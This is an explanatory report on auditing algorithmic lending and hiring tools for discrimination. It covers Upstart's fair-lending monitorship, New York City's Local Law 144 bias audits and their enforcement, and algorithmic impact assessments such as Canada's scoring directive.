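In February 2020, senators questioned six companies, including Earnest and Upstart, about their use of educational data, according to a review from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Upstart develops a model that many lenders use. The model predicts whether an applicant will default or repay early and converts the prediction into an interest rate. Upstart turns the applicant down if the rate is above every eligible lender's maximum.

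The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, had reported that month that borrowers who attended colleges serving mainly minority students were charged more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but it stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group were equal, on average, to the rest.

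In December 2020 Upstart signed the *Auditing Agreement* (2020) with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation. The agreement made Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, the independent monitor. Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million for the work, and the firm's fee could not depend on its conclusions. The two groups promised not to sue Upstart over its platform while the agreement lasted.

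Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes the access this gave the monitor. The monitor worked with Upstart's loan data, a list of the variables available to the model, and the company's estimates of applicants' race and sex. It built a close copy of the model to experiment on, and retrained promising versions inside Upstart's systems to confirm the results. Upstart could withhold source code and other sensitive details that the monitor did not reasonably need. For some tests, the monitor saw placeholders instead of the variables' real names.

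The monitor calculated impact ratios by comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, women with men, and people aged 62 or over with younger people. It looked for alternatives whenever a ratio fell below 0.90. It used a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule because it reasoned that a lender can adjust and retest an automated model far more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring test.

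In data from early 2021, both women and Black applicants had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, and it was still below that level a year later. The exact figure is secret because the agreement barred the monitor from publishing specific test results. Upstart called the disparity "an industry-wide challenge" in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The monitor also observed that lending models often show such a disparity for at least one group.

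The monitor found no evidence that any single variable worked mainly as a substitute for race, though it could not rule out that the model internally combined variables into one. It recorded some pricing disparities for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but they were too small to meet its threshold. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), a joint announcement at the end of the monitorship, stated that the monitor had found no pricing disparities.

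### How to search for a less discriminatory model

A developer can train many models on the same data, and some will produce smaller disparities than others. The monitor retrained the model repeatedly with different settings and different selections of Upstart's variables, then measured each version's prediction error and impact ratios. Plotting error against disparity shows how much accuracy is lost with each reduction in disparity.

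Suppose a lender's current model approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. Retraining produces four candidate models, all of which approve 50% of white applicants.

| Model | Added error, in points | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 | 40% | 0.80 |
| A | 3 | 41% | 0.82 |
| B | 5 | 43% | 0.86 |
| C | 8 | 42% | 0.84 |
| D | 15 | 46% | 0.92 |

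The lender can discard C, since B is both more accurate and less discriminatory. The other four form a *frontier*, on which a smaller disparity always comes with more error. If the lender accepts up to 10 points of added error, it should choose B, which approves 30 more of every 1,000 Black applicants. If it accepts 20 points, it should choose D, which approves 60 more. If it accepts none, it keeps the current model. The result of the search therefore depends on how much accuracy the lender is willing to lose.

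The monitor applied further conditions. For example, it would not recommend a model that pushed another group's ratio below 0.90 or predicted risk much less accurately for some groups than for others.

In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the monitor accepted an increase of up to 10 points on Upstart's own error measure. Of the candidate models within that limit, Model 2 improved the ratio for Black applicants the most. It also improved the ratio for Hispanic applicants, and it added 4.8 points of error. Model 4 would have raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90, but it added 15.3 points. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its existing model before the monitor finished its analysis. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart use the same method, including the same way of setting the limit, each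 time it updated its model.

### The disagreement over lost accuracy

The limit of 10 points came from the uncertainty in Upstart's measurements. Upstart divided its loan records into parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the others. The error varied from part to part, and the monitor used that variation to estimate that a fresh set of test data would give an average error within 10 points of the reported one about 68% of the time. The monitor argued that Upstart accepted this uncertainty whenever it launched a model, so an alternative within the same range should serve the business just as well.

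Upstart compared the two models on the same test data. Suppose the current model's error is 190 points on one part of the data and 210 on another, while the alternative's is 195 and 215. Each model's error varies by 20 points, but the alternative is five points worse both times. Upstart would conclude that the alternative is less accurate, while the monitor would conclude that five points is too small a difference to matter.

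Upstart had the better test of whether one model is less accurate than another. The monitor's range is an awkward measure of business need because it shrinks as a company tests more. With 15 parts instead of five, the limit would have been about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have met it. But Upstart's test cannot show whether a difference is large enough to matter to a lender, which is closer to the legal question. Before the CFPB's 2026 change, the question under the official commentary on the credit rules was whether a business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. No court had applied that wording to a case like this one.

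The monitor also estimated the financial effect. Under Model 2, 3.7% more applicants would accept loans, which would bring Upstart more fees, but the expected profit of the banks and investors that fund the loans would fall by 3.6%. For Model 4, the figures were 10.5% and 12.2%. These estimates favour the existing model because they assume that its predictions are correct, and the monitor had found that it overpredicted defaults. Model 2 predicted default alone as well as the existing model did, so its extra error probably came from predicting early repayment, which costs investors interest but does not mean that a borrower has failed to pay.

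Another test compared two simplified models. The less discriminatory one was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used for training, but only 0.4 points worse on loans made in early 2019. This suggests that small differences in testing may nearly disappear in use. The evidence is weak, though, because the monitor had chosen which variables to remove using data that included the later loans.

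Upstart replied that it depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. A company could reasonably object to a 3.6% fall in profit. But refusing any loss would rule out nearly every alternative, because developers optimise the existing model for accuracy and any alternative will usually score at least slightly worse. The monitor warned that testing on those terms "risks simply becoming window-dressing". A limit set as an acceptable loss of profit would have been easier for both sides to defend than one based on statistical uncertainty.

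### What access achieved without a power to order change

The agreement required Upstart to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time, and the monitor made the final decision on what its reports recommended. But if Upstart refused, the groups' only remedy was to end the agreement, which would free them to sue. Neither side could go to court to enforce the other's promises, except the promise to keep the unpublished reports confidential. That promise outlasted the agreement, so even after ending it, the groups could not reveal the detailed results unless a court or regulator required them to.

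Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's limit on lost accuracy, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 with the question unresolved. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the company had adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It improved the tests it runs before each update, uses the 0.90 threshold to decide when to search for alternatives, and limits variables that could reveal an applicant's age. Upstart also reported that its own search method could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

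Upstart had also offered a different remedy, a programme giving lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood. Credit law allows some programmes of this kind. The monitor and the two groups decided not to take part, but did not judge the programme's merits.

The monitor's access therefore changed how Upstart tests its model, but no public evidence shows that it led the company to use a less discriminatory one. The monitor had enough data to identify a specific alternative and estimate the tradeoff, but no authority to decide whether that tradeoff was acceptable. Meta's settlement avoided this problem by setting a deadline for agreeing on numerical targets. The Upstart agreement left the most important number, the limit on an acceptable tradeoff, to be settled after testing had begun.

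The monitoring was also slow. The monitor first measured the disparity in data from early 2021 and published its analysis of alternatives in September 2022, when the model it had studied was already out of date. Some of the delay came from the safeguards needed to protect Upstart's confidential information. The monitor noted that a company testing its own model, or a regulator testing it in confidence, could work much faster.

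### Searching with less access

A plaintiff who has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists will rarely have $1.75 million or a copy of the company's model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. Few plaintiffs have the computing power, data and expertise to train a rival to a large commercial model, and companies can resist handing over the model or its training data by claiming they are trade secrets.

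The method estimates the lowest disparity a model can achieve at each level of error, but it doesn't produce a model that achieves it. The plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. She then trains as few as seven small models, fits a formula to their results and extrapolates to a model as large as the company's. If the company's model has a much larger disparity than the formula predicts for the same error, a less discriminatory alternative should exist.

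This would make the third step of a disparate-impact case far cheaper, but the method is at an early stage. The researchers tested it on synthetic data, with one measure of accuracy and one of disparity. The company must still supply some of the information, and it could argue in court that a point on an extrapolated curve is not a model it could have adopted. The curve also cannot settle a dispute like Upstart's, where both sides knew that an alternative existed but disagreed about how much accuracy the company should give up for it.

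Chien and colleagues list the search for equally accurate, less discriminatory models as the first of five gaps between academic research on fairness and what investigators need. Researchers have shown that many models can be almost equally accurate and still differ in their disparities, which suggests that alternatives are often available. In the monitor's experience, these alternatives were usually somewhat less accurate. The two findings are compatible because a model like Model 2 still counts as "almost equally accurate", and the law has not settled whether almost equal accuracy is enough.

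Two investigators with complete access to the same model could reach opposite conclusions if they measure harm differently. New York's financial regulator investigated Apple's credit card after complaints that it discriminated against women, and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Its investigators used regression analysis, which in such cases usually compares applicants with similar finances. Upstart's monitor deliberately did not adjust for financial differences, because factors such as credit scores can themselves cause a disparity that another model would reduce.

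Investigators also lack tools for tracing bias that passes from one score into another, as when a tenant-screening score relies on a credit score. Many companies hold no data on race. When Allstate settled a case over insurance prices in 2007, it could not notify the affected customers directly because it had never recorded their race. Academic methods tend to assume complete data, but companies under investigation often hand over partial or inconsistent records, sometimes because they documented their systems badly and sometimes on purpose.

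Mortgages are an exception because federal law requires lenders to report data on their applications. Researchers at the federal credit union regulator used this public data to study racial disparities in 2022, and borrowers cited that work when they sued Navy Federal Credit Union the following year. Student and personal loans have no comparable public record. Upstart, whose impact ratios remain confidential, joined the monitor and the two groups in recommending that lawmakers create one.

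## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

The impact ratios for Upstart's lending model are still secret, but New York City requires employers to publish such ratios every year for some of their hiring software, whether or not anyone has complained. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city's Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial hiring systems. The city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. A rejected applicant can in principle look up selection rates that she would once have needed a lawsuit to obtain, but researchers found few audits in the law's first 16 months, and those audits often revealed little about how the employer's own applicants had fared.

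### Which tools the law covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar methods to give people a score, category or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in screening people for a job or promotion. The law exempts spreadsheets, junk-email filters and other ordinary tools.

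The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, narrowed the law's scope in its 2023 rule. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. For example, an employer needs an audit if it ranks applicants by a formula that gives a software score 40% of the weight, a recruiter's opinion 30% and a work sample 30%. It doesn't need one if the three are weighted equally, even though the score can still decide who gets an interview.

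The employer makes this judgment itself and doesn't have to disclose it. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can use identical software and only one will need an audit, because the requirement depends on how each describes its own hiring process. According to *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips on proposed state bills, employers can properly treat themselves as outside the city's law if human managers play the predominant role. Workday maintains that its customers' recruiters make every decision, and an employer that sees its own hiring that way could conclude that it needs no audit.

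The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific job, so an employer doesn't need an audit to use software that searches a database of résumés or invites people to apply, as DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains. It therefore doesn't cover skewed job advertising, the subject of the complaints against Facebook. For the law to apply, the job must be based at a New York office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one, unless an employment agency in the city does the screening.

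### What employers must measure and publish

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law borrows federal categories, so a full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, so it would have given Derek Mobley no evidence for his age claim.

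Combining sex and race can reveal a disparity that the broader categories conceal. In an example in DCWP's rule, a résumé screen passes women at 0.98 of the men's rate and Native American applicants at 0.85 of the white rate, but it passes Native American women at 0.79 of the rate for white men, the combined group with the highest pass rate. The example includes only 17 Native American women, seven of whom pass, so one more pass would raise their ratio to 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless figures, but it often leaves the smallest groups without a ratio.

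Many tools give each applicant a score instead of passing or rejecting anyone. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This measure can be misleading because employers rarely interview exactly the top half. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for women at that cutoff is 0.33, which the audit would not show.

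Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit results on its website, along with the date it started using the tool. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A candidate who lives in New Jersey has no right to this notice, even for a job in Manhattan. In comments on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the agency's page for the rule, the hospital group NYU Langone Health objected that the delay would make staff shortages worse. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in a year and needed data analytics to process them. The rule lets an employer avoid repeated delays by posting one general notice on its website and, after ten business days, using the tool for any later vacancy.

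The notice must tell candidates how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it. A candidate who objects to the software may have to withdraw.

An employer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, though they found it unclear whether the city should count violations by tool, applicant or vacancy. The supplier of the software faces no penalty, because the duty falls only on employers and employment agencies. The law gives candidates no new right to sue, but they keep any right they have under other laws.

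### No passing score

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so a tool can't fail its bias audit. DCWP tells employers that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". In another example from the agency's rule, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Asian women score above the median at a third of the rate of the highest-scoring group, and White applicants do so at 0.58 of the rate for Hispanic applicants. An employer with these results could publish them, give the required notices and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

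An employer that uses a biased tool might well be breaking another law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reminds employers that city, state and federal bans on discrimination still apply, and it refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Any duty to remedy the bias comes from those other laws. The city's lawyers can go to court to correct a violation of Local Law 144, but this would compel an employer to get an audit or send notices, not to make the tool fairer.

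One reasonable objection to a fixed passing score is that a fair tool will often produce a low ratio by chance, because a full audit has 23 ratios and some groups contain very few people. If the résumé screen in DCWP's example had passed everyone at a rate of 48%, there would still have been a more than one-in-three chance that seven or fewer of the 17 Native American women passed. A strict threshold would also give companies more reason to choose data that make the tool look good. But the city could have required companies to respond to a low ratio without setting a passing score. Upstart's monitor, for example, began a search for alternatives when a ratio fell below 0.90. New York doesn't require companies to search for alternatives or explain a poor result.

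The law therefore depends on people reacting to what employers publish. Job seekers are supposed to avoid employers with bad results, and employers are supposed to buy better software to avoid losing applicants. This can only work if people can find the audits.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to act as job seekers and search for audit reports and notices from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

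These figures do not show that the other 373 employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring software, or may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Employers can send the notice by email or post, so it won't always appear on a website. Some may have published an audit where the students didn't find it, or may still have been looking for an auditor. Others may have carried out an audit and decided that publishing the results was too risky.

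Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*, meaning that an outsider finds no sign of compliance but cannot tell whether the employer had anything to comply with. Researchers can therefore count the employers that follow the law but not those that break it, and anywhere from none to all of the 373 could be breaking it.

The published results are also hard to interpret, because employers may be more willing to publish good ones. An audit with a low ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's penalties. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues report in *Auditing the Audits* that 96% of the 386 impact ratios collected in the earlier study were above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may help explain this. An employer with bad results can give the software less weight and decide that the law no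 longer applies. It might also stop using the tool, which is what the law's supporters would want. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because in both cases there is no audit on the employer's website.

### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 to November 2024. The city keeps no public collection of audits, so they spent hundreds of hours looking through the websites of employers, software suppliers and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one type of job. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. By one industry estimate, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

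Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. This is compatible with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because an audit with all 23 ratios would then contain about one low ratio on average. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate below four-fifths of a white group's. The others showed no clear pattern, as one would expect if many reflected small numbers.

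The 53% figure still shows that some employers published unflattering results, and it gives researchers and lawyers a starting point for investigation. But it doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate, and the other 47% of audits don't show that the rest are fair.

Auditors also calculated the ratios in different ways. The rule compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, so an impact ratio can't exceed 1, yet 54% of audits contained a higher one. Most of these came from DCI Consulting Group, which audited tools made by the supplier HireVue for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. DCI explained its method of combining data, which sometimes compared groups with one that did not have the highest rate. For example, if three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the third group's ratio is 0.84 when measured against the second group, but 0.70 when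 measured against the first, as the rule requires.

Other required information was often missing. In 86% of audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer began using the tool. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though an employer that had stopped using a tool wouldn't have needed one. Some organisations replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which made it harder to see whether a tool had improved. Employers have to keep a summary online for only six months after they last use the tool.

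### People whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Employers usually depend on applicants to provide this information, and many decline. The rule requires the auditor to report how many applicants have missing data, but excludes them from the ratios. Several audits left out more people than they counted.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the people left out of an audit could affect its result. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 50 men and 45 women. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.90 for women. The tool also assesses 20 people who did not state their sex.

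The calculation assumes that all the missing people belong to one group. The group's selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all of them and highest if it passed all of them:

- **Lowest rate** = people known to have passed ÷ (known applicants + missing people)
- **Highest rate** = (people known to have passed + missing people) ÷ (known applicants + missing people)

The lowest possible rate for women is 45 / (100 + 20) = 37.5%, and the highest is (45 + 20) / (100 + 20) = 54.2%. Dividing each by the men's rate of 50% gives impact ratios of 0.75 and 1.08. The audit reported 0.90, but the true ratio could be below 0.8, or it could be above 1, which would mean women had a higher rate than men.

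When the researchers applied this method to the published audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the method's assumption is extreme, since the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. The calculation also keeps the other groups' rates fixed. They then tried a milder assumption, that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else. In the example, ten of the 20 missing people would be women. If the tool rejected all ten, the women's rate would be 45 / 110 = 40.9% and the ratio 0.82. Under this assumption, 28% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many ratios actually were.

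DCWP's own résumé-screening example has the same weakness. It leaves out 250 people and reports a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. If all 250 were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. For women, a much larger group in the example, the lowest possible ratio is 0.81. Missing data therefore makes the ratios for smaller groups the least reliable.

Auditors could reduce the uncertainty by estimating people's race from names and addresses, as Meta did for housing ads, but DCWP doesn't allow this. The agency has reason to be cautious, since estimates can be wrong about individuals, yet it lets auditors replace the missing data with something less reliable.

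### Borrowed and invented data

Employers must publish an audit before they use a tool, when they don't yet have results of their own. The city therefore lets a new user rely on other employers' data or on "test data", which the rule defines as any data that does not come from real use.

An employer that already uses the tool can also rely on pooled data if it contributed its own. The other employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. Suppose a large company passes 500 of 1,000 male applicants and 480 of 1,000 female applicants, a ratio of 0.96. A smaller company uses a higher cutoff and passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.60. Their pooled ratio is 0.93, and both companies can publish it. A woman rejected by the smaller company would see a reassuring figure based almost entirely on the larger company's applicants.

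Gerchick and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the reports used data from real hiring, but it was often impossible to tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. They also found reports from different employers with identical results, which they call "silent duplicates". DCI had produced all of these reports, and nearly all concerned HireVue's tools. Pooling data across employers could explain the duplicates and would be legal, but audits based on pooled data are of little use to a plaintiff, who has to connect the disparity to the employer she is suing.

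About 16% of the reports used test data. A sensible test might run realistic applications through the tool and compare the scores, but some auditors generated the scores with a random-number function instead. Random scores put roughly half of every group above the median, so if the groups are large enough, the impact ratios will usually be close to 1 whether or not the tool is biased. Another audit used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

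The rule allows test data only when there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, but DCWP has not defined that term. Its only requirement for test data is that the summary explain where the data came from. The agency said it wanted to leave room for good practice to develop in a new field. Two years of experience with random scores would be a good reason to require at least that the scores come from the tool being audited.

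### Who pays the auditor and what the auditor can see

An auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The auditor also can't work for the employer or supplier during the audit, or have a financial interest in either company. But the employer or supplier can choose the auditor, and the city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. In January 2023, a member of the public warned DCWP that auditors would have their own economic interests and might favour large clients. The commenter pointed out that auditors in finance have to follow rules too.

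The Upstart agreement prevented the monitor's fee from depending on its conclusions, but the rule has no similar clause for auditors. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason not to upset the client. Nearly all the 2024 reports that followed a 2023 report came from the same auditor. A company satisfied with good work would also rehire its auditor, so this isn't evidence of bias by itself. More worrying is how the results were used. The firm BABL AI declared that tools had "passed" various standards, including in audits of Eightfold's matching model that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm said a tool had failed. They could not identify the auditor in two reports on HiredScore, whose AI features are now part of the case against Workday.

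Auditors can also have trouble getting access to the tool, because the employer has the legal duty to get an audit but the supplier usually has the model and the training data. Auditors interviewed in an earlier study described serious difficulty getting the data they thought they needed. The law doesn't set a minimum level of access, and an auditor can produce all 23 ratios from a spreadsheet of results without examining the tool. Unlike Upstart's monitor, New York's auditors may not know what information the model uses, so they may be unable to explain a low ratio or suggest how to fix it.

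Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws give auditors more access, for example by letting them run any test they like on the supplier's system without seeing its confidential details. They also want employers to submit audits to a public register before they use a tool. The register would save researchers months of searching and stop employers from quietly replacing old results, but it wouldn't expose employers that had decided the law didn't apply to them. To find those employers, the city would need to investigate or require all employers to report every hiring tool they use, including those they consider exempt.

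### The Comptroller's audit of the city

DCWP investigated very little in the first two years. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no extra money to enforce the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described an "education-first approach" and reported few complaints.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers are obeying this law. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but a candidate would normally learn that a tool exists from the employer's notice. Without that notice, she can't provide these details. Complaints therefore work best against employers that have already complied with part of the law by giving notice.

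The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published findings in December 2025 that included a simpler reason for the lack of complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public helpline, to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools. They write for DCI, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

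DCWP reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The Comptroller also found that DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

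The 17 are potential violations, and the agency might have cleared some after a proper investigation. But the 32 companies were a favourable sample, because DCWP had taken them from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all 32 companies had published something. The review therefore could not have found the most basic violation, which is using a covered tool without publishing an audit.

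DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The agency promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, and checks on whether companies renew their audits each year. It also agreed to consult the technology office and to use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations.

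The agency refused to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding unreported violations. It said it might investigate some of the potential violations the Comptroller had found, but it would not commit to investigating all of them. These refusals matter more than the number of recommendations it accepted, because better complaint handling helps candidates who already suspect a violation, while most of the law's problems come from tools that candidates don't know about.

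Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the agency could act without a complaint but rarely did. The Comptroller's reading fits the text better, since the law lets the city's lawyers go to court over any violation without first receiving a complaint.

### New leadership in 2026

Soon after the agency gave that reply, Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Sam Levine to lead it. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission during the Biden administration. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance. In DCWP's *Fiscal Year 2027 Executive Budget Hearing* (2026), the agency told the City Council it was "fighting harder than ever before" to enforce its laws. By November it had more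 money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

So far the agency's best-known work under Levine has concerned prices, hidden fees and subscriptions, but WilmerHale tells companies to list their automated hiring tools, which suggests it expects those tools to get some attention. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's plan for regulating AI emphasises enforcing existing city laws. Local Law 144 is an obvious one to enforce, but the agency does not appear to have announced a penalty under it.

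The rules for bias audits also appear unchanged since enforcement began. DCWP's page for the rule lists only the version that took effect on July 5, 2023. The agency issued final rules on June 23, 2026, but Epstein Becker Green reported that they concerned sick leave. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the Comptroller's audit as the notable development under the city's law. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

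A study won't settle whether a particular employer needs an audit, because someone has to see how much weight the employer gives the software's score. WilmerHale notes that DCWP's commissioner can issue subpoenas. If Levine used that power to demand hiring records from employers that have published nothing, the agency could start to separate employers the law doesn't cover from those ignoring it. It wouldn't have to wait for the Council to amend the law, but it would have to reverse its 2025 decision not to look for unreported violations.

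## Impact assessments in Canada and Colorado

An employer in New York City can publish a poor bias audit and go on using the tool. Impact assessments, which examine a system before anyone uses it, come from the National Environmental Policy Act, which has a similar limit. Since 1970, the act has required US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project, and the alternatives to it, before approving it, but it doesn't require them to choose the least harmful option. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a planned ski resort in Washington State, the Supreme Court explained that the Forest Service could have approved the resort after a proper study even if the area lost its whole herd of mule deer.

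The study still mattered because other people could act on it. Agencies had to publish drafts and answer comments, and opponents could ask a court to halt a project until the agency fixed gaps in the study. An agency that expected such a suit had a reason to change the project first. The Supreme Court weakened this pressure in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) by telling judges to defer to agencies on what a study has to cover. A law on algorithms that required a similar study but left out the comments and lawsuits would create even less pressure.

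### Real and symbolic compliance

Andrew Selbst, who wrote *Big Data's Disparate Impact* with Solon Barocas, applied the environmental model to algorithms in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017). He proposed that police forces write an impact statement before they adopt predictive software. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he considered how private companies would respond to a similar duty.

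One purpose of an assessment is to make developers think about harm while they can still change the design. Whether it does depends on the company's good faith, since outsiders don't know which designs it considered or what its data contain. A company that fears lawsuits will write down as little as it can, and one with a product to launch won't look hard for reasons to delay it. Selbst therefore expected assessments to do little to prevent harm at first.

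Selbst was more hopeful about assessments as a record for regulators and the public, because a record is useful even if some companies comply poorly. If 200 lenders had to report what their models predict and which alternatives they had tried, some would write almost nothing, but a regulator could still learn which tests are common and affordable and write a more exact rule next time. Selbst also thought that writing such documents might slowly become normal professional practice among developers. The assessments can only inform policy, though, if companies share them with people outside the company.

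The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to Title VII, an earlier law that banned discrimination without specifying what counted as compliance. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Some of these helped workers, and others changed very little. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges, who can't observe discrimination directly, came to treat the existence of a policy or an office as evidence that the employer had behaved fairly, so employers in effect helped define what the law required of them.

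*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges became more likely over time to infer fair treatment from employers' antidiscrimination policies and procedures, especially when the plaintiff had little power. Better procedures could explain part of the rise, but the study was concerned with judges who did not examine whether the procedures worked. The same could happen with impact assessments if companies can fill them with general statements about fairness and courts accept them as proof of care.

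### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal government scores its assessments numerically, which leaves less room for general statements. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that a federal department uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. It has applied since April 2019. Before putting a system into service, the department must complete a questionnaire and publish the results.

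According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk answers add up to a raw score of at most 169 points. Suppose a department plans to use a model that recommends which applications for a benefit to refuse, and its answers produce these invented scores:

| Risk area | Maximum points | Example |
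|---|---|---|
| Project: reasons for automating, people served | 22 | 12 |
| System: what it does and who built it | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm: whether it can explain its results, use of protected traits | 15 | 9 |
| Decision: the kind of decision it affects | 8 | 5 |
| Impact: effects on rights, health, income and so on | 52 | 27 |
| Data: sources, personal information, bias | 55 | 32 |
| Total | 169 | 94 |

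The total is 94 out of 169, or 56%. A system is at Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that, so this system is at Level III, "high impact".

The safeguards can earn up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of them, or 62 points, can deduct 15% from the raw score. In the example, 61 points would leave the score at 94 and the system at Level III. One more point, which could come from an audit trail or a consultation, would lower the score to 94 × 0.85 = 79.9, or 47%, and move the system down to Level II.

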